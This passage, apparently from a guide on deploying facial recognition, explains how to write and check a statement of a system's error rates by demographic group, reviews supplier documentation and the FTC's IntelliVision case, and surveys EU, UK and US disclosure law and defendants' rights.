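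Based on the work on labels, a deployer could hide the similarity score and rank order until the reviewer has written down a judgement. Nobody appears to have tested this in a working police unit, but it is easy enough to try. A deployer can also mix known false matches in with the real ones and count how many each reviewer catches. The test pairs should come from the deployer's own algorithm at its own threshold, and from every group it searches for.

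No experiment has shown that requiring corroboration works, but the wrongful arrests are a strong argument for it. Evidence such as height, pregnancy or a sound alibi does not depend on facial resemblance, so it can expose an error that the software, the operator and the witness all share. In a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested over stolen watches, Detroit's police agreed not to make arrests on a search result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

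The detective unit can adopt that rule as it stands, and require the officer to write down what else links the suspect to the crime before anyone approaches him. The shop rarely has other evidence when an alert arrives, so it can instead have a second employee compare the faces without hearing the first one's opinion, and limit what staff may do in response. If the match is wrong, watching a customer more closely does little harm, but searching his bag in front of other shoppers does a great deal.

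## Writing and checking a statement of a system's limits

By now the shop has chosen software, moved its cameras, run a test, set a threshold and decided how staff will check alerts. Its manager knows where the system fails, but the guard at the door, the next manager and the customer the guard stops do not. They need a statement of limits, a written account by the developer or deployer of where and for whom the system is less accurate.

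### A poor statement and a good one

"99% accurate, tested by NIST" is a poor statement because readers can't tell what the 99% measures. If it is the share of wanted people whom the software recognises, the rate of false alerts is still unknown. If it is the share of comparisons between strangers that the software gets right, the false match rate (FMR) is 1%, and a watchlist of 300 people would trigger a false alert for about 95% of innocent customers. The mention of NIST doesn't help, since NIST does not certify software.

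A good statement for the shop might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Software | System S: recogniser 4.2, face detector 2.1 |
| Intended use | Live alerts at indoor shop entrances, with up to 300 adults on the watchlist and two employees checking each alert |
| Excluded uses | Searches of stored footage; outdoor cameras; watchlists that include children |
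| Test | An independent laboratory, paid by the developer, February 2026; 1,600 adults walked through two shop entrances, with and without their portraits on the watchlist |
| Setting | Threshold of 62 against 30,000 faces; false alerts scaled down to 300 faces after checks at three sizes |
| Lighting | Recognised 87% of people on the watchlist in front light, 62% against a bright doorway, 51% after dark |
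| No face found | 2% of walks in front light; 15% against a bright doorway (Black volunteers 19%, White volunteers 11%); all counted as misses |
| Not known | Results for Asian customers, people over 75, wheelchair users and people with covered faces; false alerts in poor light |
| Test again | After any change to software, threshold, cameras or lighting; if the watchlist passes 300; after three false alerts in a week |

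The statement also gives results for each group in front light, with the range in which the true rate probably lies (95% confidence).

| Group (400 people each) | False alerts per 10,000 visits | Share of people on the watchlist recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 3.0 (1.7–5.2) | 85% (81–88%) |
| Black men | 1.0 (0.4–2.5) | 88% (84–91%) |
| White women | 0.8 (0.3–2.2) | 86% (82–89%) |
| White men | 0.3 (0.0–1.4) | 89% (86–92%) |

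The shop had decided to accept at most two false alerts per 10,000 visits, both on average and for the worst-affected group. System S is within that limit on average (1.3), for all women (1.9) and for all Black people (2.0). The shop can tell only from the row for Black women, at 3.0, that it needs a stricter threshold or different software.

Results for combinations of groups matter outside software too. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories, but the secretaries were White women and the factory workers were Black men.

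The "not known" row keeps a reader from taking an omission as approval, and the "test again" row sets when the statement expires. A buyer can base the list of contents on the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, which, according to BSI's *Biometric performance testing and reporting*, covers failures to capture a face, recognition errors, statistical uncertainty, threshold settings and procurement. A contract should name the edition, because ISO (2024) published the standard in October 2024 and already lists it for revision.

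### From model cards to suppliers' documents

Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards at a conference in January 2019. A model card is a one- or two-page record with nine sections, including intended use, test data and results by group. They wrote that it should also cover cameras and lighting, and that a digital card should ideally have a slider that shows how the error rates change with the threshold. Their example card, for software that detects smiles, gives error rates by age and sex with 95% confidence intervals. The card shows that the software often labelled older men as smiling when they were not, and it lists the lack of testing by race or skin type as a caveat.

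"Model Cards for Model Reporting" warns that a model card is only as reliable as the person who writes it, and that a standard format is unlikely to prevent misleading cards soon.

Many developers left the most useful sections, limitations and evaluation, out of their model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined models of all kinds on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, as of October 2022. Of the 74,970 models, 32,111 had a card. Of those cards, 74% described the training, but only 17% had a section on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation, which tended to give overall scores. One of the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each. Testing a system on enough people from each group takes far more work than that, so writing the card is not the main obstacle.

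Large suppliers of facial recognition adopted similar documents. Microsoft published a "transparency note" for its Face service in March 2019, and Amazon launched "service cards" in November 2022, as reported in Biometric Update's *Amazon rolling out AI service cards for transparency on facial recognition limitations*. The next table compares two current examples with the list above. One is *Rekognition face matching*, the service card from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The other is Microsoft's transparency note as it appeared online in June 2026, read together with its accuracy page, *Characteristics, limitations, and best practices for improving accuracy*.

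| Item | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | The release current on 30 October 2024 | Names its models; the oldest runs by default |
| Uses | Two broad uses; no police criminal investigations | Long lists of approved and excluded uses |
| Test data and tester | iBeta, an outside laboratory; clear images; no number of people | One unnamed dataset |
| Threshold | 95 in the test | 0.1 to 0.9, with a default of 0.5 |
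| Database size | None | None |
| Errors by group | The worst of six groups, which it does not name | None |
| Uncertainty | None | None |
| Image conditions | Describes difficulties, without error rates | Limits on face size and head angle, without error rates |
| Failures to find a face | No rate | No rate |
| Little-tested groups | None named | Under-18s and over-65s |
| New test | If the images or the service change | Before a large rollout |

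Amazon's card has the better measurements. iBeta tested the software on clear, well-lit identity photographs of people in six groups defined by sex and skin tone. In the worst group, the software missed 0.028% of true matches and falsely matched 0.00012% of pairs of different people, or about one pair in 830,000.

Readers can't tell how precise a reported false match rate of one in 830,000 is without the number of comparisons. If the test found one false match in 830,000 comparisons, the true rate could be as high as one in 150,000, whereas a hundred false matches in 83 million comparisons would put the true rate within about 20% of the reported one.

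Even if the shop's cameras took equally good pictures, a false match rate of one in 830,000 and a watchlist of 300 would produce 3.6 false alerts per 10,000 visits from the worst-affected group, which is over the shop's limit. The card also includes a threshold of 80 for searching films and photo albums, but no error rates at that setting.

Microsoft's documents contain no error rate for any demographic group. In *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* (2022), the company said it was collecting data on differences between groups and assessing how to present them. Its accuracy page instead has a table of "theoretical" false positive rates, which fall exactly tenfold with each 0.1 increase in the threshold. The table applies to a model called recognition_03, but on the same page Microsoft advises customers to use the latest models and recommends recognition_04 for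 people in masks. The June 2026 note had the placeholder "insert purpose" instead of a stated purpose.

Microsoft is right that it cannot give one accuracy figure for every system customers might build with its software, but it could still publish results for a stated set of images at a stated threshold, as Amazon does. Both companies tell customers to test on their own images, which is sound advice but not a reason for a developer to withhold results it already has.

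The excluded uses are the strongest part of Microsoft's documents. The shop can learn that the service does not work on large-scale live camera streams. The detective unit can learn that Microsoft approves searches to help prosecute or defend suspects already in custody but bars US state and local police altogether. Amazon's card also rules out the detective unit's work. Both companies' documents would therefore keep a careful buyer from making the wrong purchase, but neither company's would let a suitable buyer estimate how many errors to expect.

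### Accurate figures that mislead

A developer can improve an overall average without changing the software. If White men made up 70% of the people in System S's test and the other three groups 10% each, its average would fall from 1.3 false alerts per 10,000 visits to 0.65. The rate for Black women would still be 3.0. A reader who has only an average also needs to know how many people from each group were tested and the highest rate for any group.

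Test results from a different version can make software look better or worse than it is. When Joy Buolamwini reported errors in Amazon's software, the company objected that she had not used the latest version, and that software for analysing faces is separate from software for recognising them, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*. An outside test of the newest recognition software would have been more informative, but Amazon did not submit it to NIST's 2019 study, saying that customers could not download it for testing. Privacy SOS pointed out that 99 other developers had packaged theirs. A buyer can compare the version number in the test report with the one the installed software displays.

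Good photographs produce the highest scores. In reply to the same NIST study, a biometrics trade association cited five algorithms that were at least 99.9% accurate "under suitable conditions with good photos, lighting etc.", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face scan report*. The association stated the condition, but the figure misleads when a salesman omits it or a police force repeats the number for a street camera. Corsight's results in Chelmsford showed how far such a score can fall. The shop can check such a figure by comparing the size, lighting and angle of the test faces with those in its own sample of 400.

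"No significant bias" may mean only that the test was small. Suppose a system wrongly flags five of 100 Black volunteers and one of 100 White volunteers. If the software treated both groups alike, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in five, so the developer could truthfully report no statistically significant difference. But the results are also compatible with the system wrongly flagging Black people about 40 times as often as White people. The statement should give the range of differences compatible with the results, so that readers can see how large a gap the test might have missed.

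The task being tested also matters. Amazon's finding of "no significant difference" across 12,000 images of people of six ethnicities came from a test of software that guesses a person's sex, so it is not evidence about false matches, regardless of sample size.

### The case against IntelliVision

IntelliVision Technologies, a developer in San Jose, California, supplied the facial recognition in a home alarm system and a smart-home touch panel sold by its parent company. Residents registered their faces and then scanned them to gain access. From late 2018, IntelliVision claimed on its website that its software had "zero gender or racial bias", had been trained on "millions of faces", and could not be fooled by any photo or video. It told trade customers that the software was among the most accurate on the market. Quartz found a fact sheet that put accuracy "as high as +99%", which describes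 only the best result.

In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, accused the company of making false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims. The complaint, the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, sets out the evidence:

- IntelliVision had sent its algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. By December 2023, none of them was among the 100 with the fewest misses.
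- The NIST results showed error rates that differed by sex and region of birth, and the company had no tests of its own to support a claim of zero bias.
- It had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, then used technology to create variants of those images.
- Its tests of the anti-spoofing feature were too weak to support an unqualified claim, and they did not compare demographic groups.

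Much of this evidence was on NIST's public website while the company was advertising, so a buyer who looked up the algorithm there could have rejected two of the claims in an afternoon.

In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) explained why the FTC did not have to decide what bias is to bring its bias charge against IntelliVision. He wrote that unequal error rates are only one possible definition, and that others might consider the developer's intentions or diligence. But because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, the company had to be able to support every reasonable interpretation, including that "zero bias" meant equal error rates. A statement of limits should therefore report the error rates instead of using the word "bias".

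IntelliVision settled, so no court tested the allegations. Under the terms described in the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the company may not misrepresent its software's accuracy, its performance across sexes, ethnicities and skin tones, or its resistance to spoofing. It may make claims about accuracy or lack of bias only if it already has competent and reliable testing to support them, meaning objective tests by qualified people using methods that experts accept. It must record the dates, methods and results of its tests, the number and source of the images and people, and any demographic data. It must also record any changes to lighting or angle, and anything that contradicts the results.

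The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions. It imposed no fine, but each later violation could cost up to $51,744, according to the FTC. Nobody submitted a public comment, and the commissioners approved the final order 5–0. Digital Policy Alert's *FTC issued final order in investigation into IntelliVision regarding alleged bias* dates the final order to 13 January 2025.

The FTC told other sellers at the time, in *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies?* (Ensor, 2024), that they need proof when they make a claim and that "testing after the fact isn't enough". But the order governs what IntelliVision claims and does not require it to publish any error rate. The company could comply by making no claims about accuracy, which would leave its customers knowing even less.

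The FTC can also set aside such orders, as it did in December 2025 with its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing company. It said the complaint had been legally inadequate and the order burdened innovation. It was acting on a White House instruction to review all its final orders, according to Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026). IntelliVision was still on the FTC's list of cases in May 2026. The order against IntelliVision looks safer than Rytr's because it rests on specific advertising claims, whereas the FTC now says the Rytr case condemned a service for how people might use it.

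### Who needs which version

A buyer needs the full statement and the test report before signing, and a contractual right to new results whenever the developer changes the software. The developer can supply the rows on versions, excluded uses and laboratory tests, but only the deployer can fill in the rows on its own cameras, watchlist and threshold.

Few guards will read two tables while a customer walks away, so the shop's guard needs a card with a few instructions, such as "After dark, do not approach anyone solely because of an alert, because nobody has measured false alerts in poor light." A police operator has more time but also needs firm limits, including a minimum face size for searches and a ban on searching with images of masked suspects.

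Regulators should get the records behind the statement, including records of tests that went badly. The list of records IntelliVision must keep is a good model. A regulator can't check a percentage without the counts behind it. The UK's data protection regulator could not question the bias in the Police National Database while the Home Office withheld the laboratory's findings.

The shop could tell the public the main results in a notice at the entrance: "We expect to wrongly flag about one visitor in 8,000, and about one Black woman in 3,300." It can reasonably leave out which camera works badly after dark, since a thief could exploit that, but this reason doesn't apply to error rates by group.

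A person accused after a facial recognition search needs the details of that search as well as the general statement of the system's limits. Mitchell and colleagues expected people affected by a model to use its model card when seeking a remedy, but an average error rate is weak evidence in an individual case. The defence lawyer needs the probe image as police submitted it, the software version, the threshold, the size of the database, and every other candidate the search returned, with their scores. If the police force's statement excludes masked faces and the person in the probe image wears a mask, the lawyer can show that police used the software outside its tested limits.

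In September 2026 a Tennessee woman who had spent six months in jail sued over a false match. She alleges that North Dakota police treated the match as enough to arrest her without corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). The Federation of American Scientists describes what appears to be the same case, in which police accused a Tennessee grandmother of bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She could not pay her bills from jail and lost her home.

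## What the law requires to be disclosed, and to whom

As of December 2026, no law in force in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States imposes a general duty on developers of facial recognition software to disclose, before a sale, how its error rates differ between demographic groups. The EU has enacted such a duty for many identification systems, but it does not apply until December 2027. The UK government has promised compulsory bias testing for police systems but has not yet put a bill before Parliament. A few US states impose duties when the buyer is a police force or another public body.

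| Law | Who must act | What they must disclose | To whom, and when | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Developers of remote identification systems | Accuracy, conditions that affect it and, "when appropriate", results for groups | Deployers, with the product | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Public bodies that deploy those systems | Who could be harmed, and how | The market regulator, before first use | Penalties that each country sets |
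| UK Equality Act 2010 | Police and other public bodies | No set document, but they must look into possible bias | A court, if someone sues | A ruling that the use was unlawful |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Companies that make claims about their software | Evidence for those claims | The FTC, when it investigates | An order, then fines for violating it |
| Washington and Colorado state laws | Public agencies and their suppliers | The agency's report on errors; the supplier's software, for testing | The public, before use; independent testers | The agency cannot lawfully use a supplier that refuses tests |
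| Virginia's 2022 law | Suppliers to local police | NIST results | The state, before approval and then yearly | No approval |
| New Jersey case law | Prosecutors | Details of the search and the software | The defendant, before trial | A court order, or a new trial |

### What EU developers will have to tell buyers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement by comparing them with a database. In the EU, the detective unit's searches and the shop's cameras would both count, although data protection law would often forbid a shop to use such cameras at all.

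According to the law firm CMS's *EU AI Act questions and answers*, Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. The developer must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them, but does not have to show the data to a buyer.

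Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, and the developer must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the accuracy the developer found in testing, "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific groups (European Commission, *Article 13*).

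The Act's disclosure requirement is therefore firmer for darkness, blur and distance than for ethnicity and sex. Until a regulator or court settles the question, a developer could argue that group results are inappropriate for its system, though it is hard to think of a facial recognition system for which that would be true, given the gaps that NIST keeps finding. Article 13 also does not specify which groups to report, so a developer might leave out combined groups such as Black women.

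Regulators will get more information than buyers. Developers must prepare technical documentation before the sale, and the Act's list of its required contents includes accuracy for specific groups, without the words "when appropriate". Developers must also upload their instructions for use to a public EU database, where a shopper could look up the limits of a shop's system. Systems for policing and border control are exempt from this rule.

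Biometric systems are also the only ones on the Act's list of high-risk uses that may need a certificate from an outside body, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. A developer that follows recognised European standards can assess itself instead.

When a system combines parts from several companies, the Act requires each supplier to agree in writing what information it will give the company that assembles the system. The July amendment adds fines for breaking this rule. Free, open-source parts are exempt, so the maker of a kiosk like System B, whose OpenCV detector missed many dark-skinned travellers, would have to find the problem through its own tests.

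### Checks of one claimed identity

The Act's high-risk list leaves out one-to-one verification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). A developer that sells only passport gates will therefore have no duty under Article 13 to state their accuracy for any demographic group, even after 2027.

One argument for the AI Act's exemption for verification is that an honest traveller rejected by a gate can usually go to a staffed desk. But some of the widest gaps in NIST's tables come from verification, and a rejection can cause more harm than a short delay. The Congressional Research Service reports that US landlords use facial recognition at building entrances, and that advocacy groups fear these systems will frequently refuse entry to some residents, such as Black women. The AI Act would not require a statement of limits for a door lock in Paris that checked one claimed identity.

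### What EU deployers will have to do

Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the developer's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. If it controls the input images, it must make sure they suit the system's purpose. The limits stated in the instructions are therefore legally binding. If they exclude masked faces, a detective who runs a search on a masked face breaks the law.

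Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, with separate rules for the police. Deployers do not have to say how often the system is wrong. For retrospective searches, police need permission from a court or an independent authority, but not for the first identification of a suspect from facts linked directly to the crime. That exception covers much of the detective unit's work. Police must also report their use of such systems to regulators each year.

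Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. Ordinary shops are exempt. The assessment must identify the groups likely to be affected, the harms they could suffer and what will happen if those harms occur, and the organisation must notify the market regulator of the results.

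Since July 2026, the new Article 4a has given deployers a clearer legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must protect the records, keep them from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The article does not require deployers to check for bias.

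### A long wait for existing systems

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment moved the date for identification systems to 2 December 2027 because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

Software already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the model, so it extends to copies sold later. A developer that sells the first copy of a system in November 2027 could still be selling the same system in 2029 without telling buyers its error rates. But public authorities and their developers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system has not changed.

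The exemption could encourage developers to leave old networks unchanged. A developer that retrains its network to reduce false matches among Black women risks making a significant change, which would require it to comply with the whole Act. Old versions can stay in use for a long time, as Cognitec's 2020 software did at the police forces that kept using it.

The maximum fine for breaking most of these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies it is whichever is lower, so a small developer with a turnover of €40 million could be fined at most €1.2 million. The amendment extends the lower limit to somewhat larger companies. Each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

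Since February 2025, the Act has banned police from using live identification in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes. Even then, police need a fundamental rights assessment and prior authorisation, except in urgent cases.

### Bridges and the supplier's secrets

In the UK, section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities, including the police, to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. This public sector equality duty does not mention software, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal applied it to live facial recognition in a case that Ed Bridges, a Cardiff campaigner, had brought against South Wales Police.

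The force used software from NEC. A company witness said NEC had trained it on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on a wide range of ethnicities. NEC would not release the details for others to check because it considered them commercially confidential. The judges called this understandable, but said it did not enable the force to meet "its own, non-delegable, duty". The force should have satisfied itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software had no unacceptable bias, but it had never tried.

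The force also relied on officers reviewing each alert before acting. The court answered that people make mistakes too, particularly when identifying faces, and that the duty concerns how an authority reaches its decision. An officer's analysis of past alerts was also inadequate because the force had deleted the data of everyone who triggered no alert, so it did not know what share of the people scanned came from each group. Essex's operational records have a similar weakness.

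The judges declared the use unlawful partly because the police had failed to investigate whether the software was biased. They did not rule that it was biased. A force that tests its system, finds a gap in accuracy between groups and gives good reasons for continuing may therefore comply. The judges did not specify how many people a test needs, or require the force to publish it.

*Bridges* gives a police force a strong reason to reject any supplier that won't share its results, but it puts no duty on NEC. No UK law requires a developer to disclose group error rates before a sale. A buyer who relied on a false answer could sue for misrepresentation, but would seldom have a claim if the developer said nothing.

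The equality duty doesn't bind the shop, but the Equality Act forbids it to discriminate against customers. A customer would have to bring a case, probably without the figures to prove it. Data protection law requires the shop to assess the risks to people before it switches the cameras on, but not to publish the assessment. If the shop cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the ICO, which can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches of data protection law.

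### The UK framework of November 2026

The Home Office's *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework* opens its legal case for reform with the *Bridges* ruling. The Home Office ran a public consultation from December 2025 to February 2026 and announced its plans on 4 November. Liberty, the civil liberties group whose solicitors acted for Bridges, said in the consultation that reform was long overdue. It wanted a model closer to the EU's, with a short list of permitted purposes in legislation and independent authorisation for the most intrusive uses.

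The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) sets out the government's plan to require rigorous, independent tests of law enforcement technologies for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would oversee police use and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a system. The government would write a binding code of practice for police and a separate one for businesses, including shops.

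The Home Office consultation said that algorithms the department funds must have independent bias tests, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework*. This is currently a condition of funding. A statutory rule could also cover software that a police force buys with its own money.

The announcement leaves out most of what a disclosure law needs. It does not specify who chooses the tester, how large a gap between groups would make a system fail, or whether anyone must publish the results. It also does not give a person accused after a search any right to see them. Without a duty to publish, the new law could allow the Home Office to withhold findings again, as it did for 21 months with those on the Police National Database.

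In the announcement, the Home Office says independent testing has proved that its new algorithm for retrospective searches, which forces can adopt from 2027, is "highly accurate and without bias". But the National Physical Laboratory's perfect score for Idemia applied only to good photographs and a middle range of thresholds. IntelliVision got into trouble in the United States for a similarly unqualified claim.

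William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, supports the plan but found it short of detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November, he asked how national technical standards would emerge, who would judge whether each application works, how the rules would be enforced on businesses, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. The Police Reform Bill, which is to put the plan into law, had not reached Parliament.

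The framework would replace several existing oversight roles with one body (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026). Data protection law would continue to apply, and the ICO insists that it stay central (*Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*, 2026). The framework covers only England and Wales (EconoTimes, *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details*, 2026). In September, Scotland's biometrics commissioner was still asking for a law on live facial recognition (O'Sullivan, *Scotland's biometrics commissioner renews call for legislation*, 2026).

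### No general duty in US federal law

No federal law requires a US developer to test its software for differences in accuracy between demographic groups, or to disclose them before a sale. A May 2026 Congressional Research Service report still lists compulsory NIST evaluation as something Congress "might consider", along with making it a condition of federal funding. The US Commission on Civil Rights recommended in 2024 that Congress tell NIST to report error rates by demographic group and require tests of deployed systems twice a year.

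The FTC mainly enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It accused IntelliVision of deception for what the company said about its technology, and Rite Aid of unfair practices for how the chain used facial recognition. It brought both cases after the technology was in use. If a developer publishes no accuracy claims, the FTC has little to check. Its authority also covers only businesses, so it does not oversee police departments.

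An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office gave federal agencies a year to start assessing the effects of "high-impact" AI and testing it before use. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system or obtain a waiver from its own chief AI officer. The memorandum sets no maximum error rate for any group and does not require suppliers to publish anything.

These rules give little help to someone whose face a federal officer scans in the street. The Congressional Research Service describes Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration officers reportedly use to photograph people and search for their faces in government records. The immigration agency does not have to let people opt out, and it keeps each photograph for 15 years. No federal statute requires it to tell them how often the app is wrong for people in their demographic group.

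### States that attach conditions to public use

Washington passed the first detailed state law in 2020, and Colorado followed its model in 2022. Both require a public agency to write an accountability report before it uses facial recognition. Washington requires the report to describe the rate of false matches, the possible effects on protected groups, and how the agency will deal with independently measured error rates above 1%. Washington also requires the agency to publish the report at least 90 days before operational use.

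The 1% limit is less strict than it sounds because the law does not specify what to divide the errors by. If the limit is 1% of comparisons, a system could meet it and still flag almost every innocent visitor to the shop.

The laws' rule on test access does more good, though it depends on somebody paying for a test. An agency must require its supplier to provide a technical connection through which independent testers can measure accuracy and unfair differences between groups. If they find a material, unfair difference, the supplier must produce and carry out a plan to reduce it, within 90 days in Washington. The supplier need not hand over its source code or training data, which largely answers the objection NEC raised in *Bridges*.

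In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's permission. A 2022 act allowed it for listed purposes, but only with software that had found at least 98% of true matches in a relevant NIST test, with "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. The act also required suppliers to provide new NIST results every year. Since the state has reversed its policy once, a police force should check the current code before relying on these terms.

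The 98% requirement tests for the wrong error because it does not limit false matches. All 25 algorithms in Paravision's comparison would have met it, including those with the highest false match rates for older West African women. The act could have excluded those algorithms only by requiring "minimal performance variations", a phrase it did not define. A legal standard would protect people better if it set a maximum false match rate, measured at a stated threshold, for the worst-affected group.

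These three laws apply only to public bodies and their suppliers, so they don't help a shop. Illinois requires private companies that collect face data to give notice and get consent, but not to disclose accuracy figures. A private buyer in the United States must generally rely on its contract to get error rates.

### What H.R. 4695 would change

The most detailed federal proposal is the *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (H.R. 4695), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July 2025. It would apply to federal, state and local police. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

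Police could not start using a new system until an independent test had measured its accuracy and any significant differences by race, ethnicity, gender or age. After that, they would need two tests every year. NIST would run one on pictures and databases like those the police use. An independent body would run the other on the whole system in operation, including the effect of the people who review matches. Police could not use a system that failed a minimum standard.

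The bill would require the government to publish summaries of the annual tests, but not of the test before first use, so the public might see no results until the police had used a system for months. One clause of the bill leaves the minimum standard to NIST, while another requires the Justice Department to set it.

Under the bill, an arrested person would receive any accuracy reports, each probe image, a description of any changes to it, and the ranked list of candidates. Police would also have to name the database. A defence lawyer also needs the similarity scores, the threshold and the size of the database, but the bill does not expressly require their disclosure. It sets no deadline for handing over the documents.

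Courts would exclude evidence from unlawful searches. The person searched for could claim at least $50,000 for each violation, unless the police had relied in good faith on, for example, a court order. States and local governments that broke the rules could lose 15% of a federal policing grant. All these penalties would fall on the police. The developer would need to cooperate with the tests to keep its police customers, but it could sell the same software to a shop without disclosing anything.

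### What a defendant can demand

Until such a bill passes, defendants must rely mostly on general rules about fair trials. *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 US Supreme Court decision, requires prosecutors to hand over evidence that favours the accused and could affect the outcome. Courts have disagreed about whether this includes information about how a facial recognition search worked.

In a 2018 Florida case, police had identified Willie Lynch as the seller of $50 worth of cocaine after a facial recognition search that also returned other people. He asked for their photographs. An appeal court refused him a new trial because he could not show that the photographs would probably have changed the verdict, which was hard to do without seeing them.

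A New Jersey appeal court took the opposite view in *State v. Arteaga* in June 2023. After an armed robbery at a shop in 2019, a New Jersey intelligence centre ran a facial recognition search on an image from the security video and found no match. Detectives then sent the video to New York police, whose search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses later picked him out of sets of photographs.

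Arteaga's requests included the software's name, version and error rates, the original and edited images, the other candidates and the analyst's qualifications. The trial judge refused them. The appeal judges reversed that decision, reasoning that the defence needed the information to test the software's reliability, challenge the witnesses and argue that someone else had committed the robbery. They did not accept that the search became irrelevant once witnesses had confirmed its result.

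*Arteaga* binds trial courts in New Jersey, but courts elsewhere may consider it without having to follow it. In January 2025 a trial judge in Cleveland, Ohio, ruled on a different failure to disclose. Police investigating a murder had obtained a search warrant without telling the judge who issued it that their suspect came from a facial recognition search, and the trial judge threw out the evidence from that warrant. Prosecutors appealed, and a trial ruling of this kind does not bind other courts.

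Some US states require disclosure by statute. In Washington and Colorado, agencies that used facial recognition on a defendant must tell the defendant before trial. Maryland's 2024 law requires prosecutors to disclose any use of facial recognition and identify the system and databases. In England and Wales, prosecutors must disclose material that could reasonably undermine their case or help the defence, but no rule specifies which details of a facial recognition search they must disclose.

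Disclosure under all these rights comes late. Arteaga's appeal succeeded three and a half years after the robbery, and many defendants plead guilty before they could win such an argument. The rights also mostly cover documents that the police or prosecutors hold or can obtain. If a police force bought its software without asking for error rates by demographic group, its files won't contain them.

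## Deciding whether to deploy, restrict, pause or refuse

The law seldom requires developers to disclose the error rates a deployer needs, and it almost never sets a maximum, so the deployer has to set its own conditions for deployment. By this stage it should have the developer's statement of limits, its own test results and an estimate of how many people the system will wrongly flag. It can then deploy the system as planned, restrict it to the uses and conditions in which it passed, pause until it has the missing evidence or has fixed a fault, or refuse the system.

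### Seven questions

| Question | Evidence | Who signs | If there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use lawful, and would something simpler do? | Written purpose, legal assessment, alternatives considered | The director or chief officer responsible | Refuse |
| Where, and for whom, does the software fail? | Statement of limits, full test report, exact version | Head of purchasing | Pause if the report is on its way; refuse if the supplier withholds it |
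| Do the tests cover our images? | A random sample of the deployer's images, set against the test images | Whoever runs the cameras or chooses the probe images | Restrict to the tested conditions |
| Does it work here? | A staged test with the deployer's own cameras, database and threshold | A tester independent of the supplier | Pause |
| How many people from each group will it wrongly flag? | Error rates multiplied by expected searches, with ranges | The executive who will answer for the mistakes | Pause |
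| What will happen to those people? | Rules for staff; reviewers' scores on known false matches | Head of operations | Restrict to alerts on which nobody acts |
| Who will notice if it gets worse? | A log, a retest plan and a named person who can switch it off | A senior manager outside the team that uses it | Pause |

The worst answer decides the outcome. An excellent test result can't make up for having no rules on how staff treat a flagged customer.

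The person who signs off on the number of people wrongly flagged should not be someone whose targets depend on the system. UK police chiefs lowered the threshold on the national database again after forces complained about lost leads. A separate signatory should resist this kind of pressure. In a small shop, the owner may have to sign off on almost everything, but someone from outside can still do the testing.

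### When the supplier will not answer

When a deployer asks a supplier for error rates by group, the supplier may provide a report, admit that it has never run such a test, or say that the results are confidential. The admission is at least useful, because the deployer can then offer to arrange a test.

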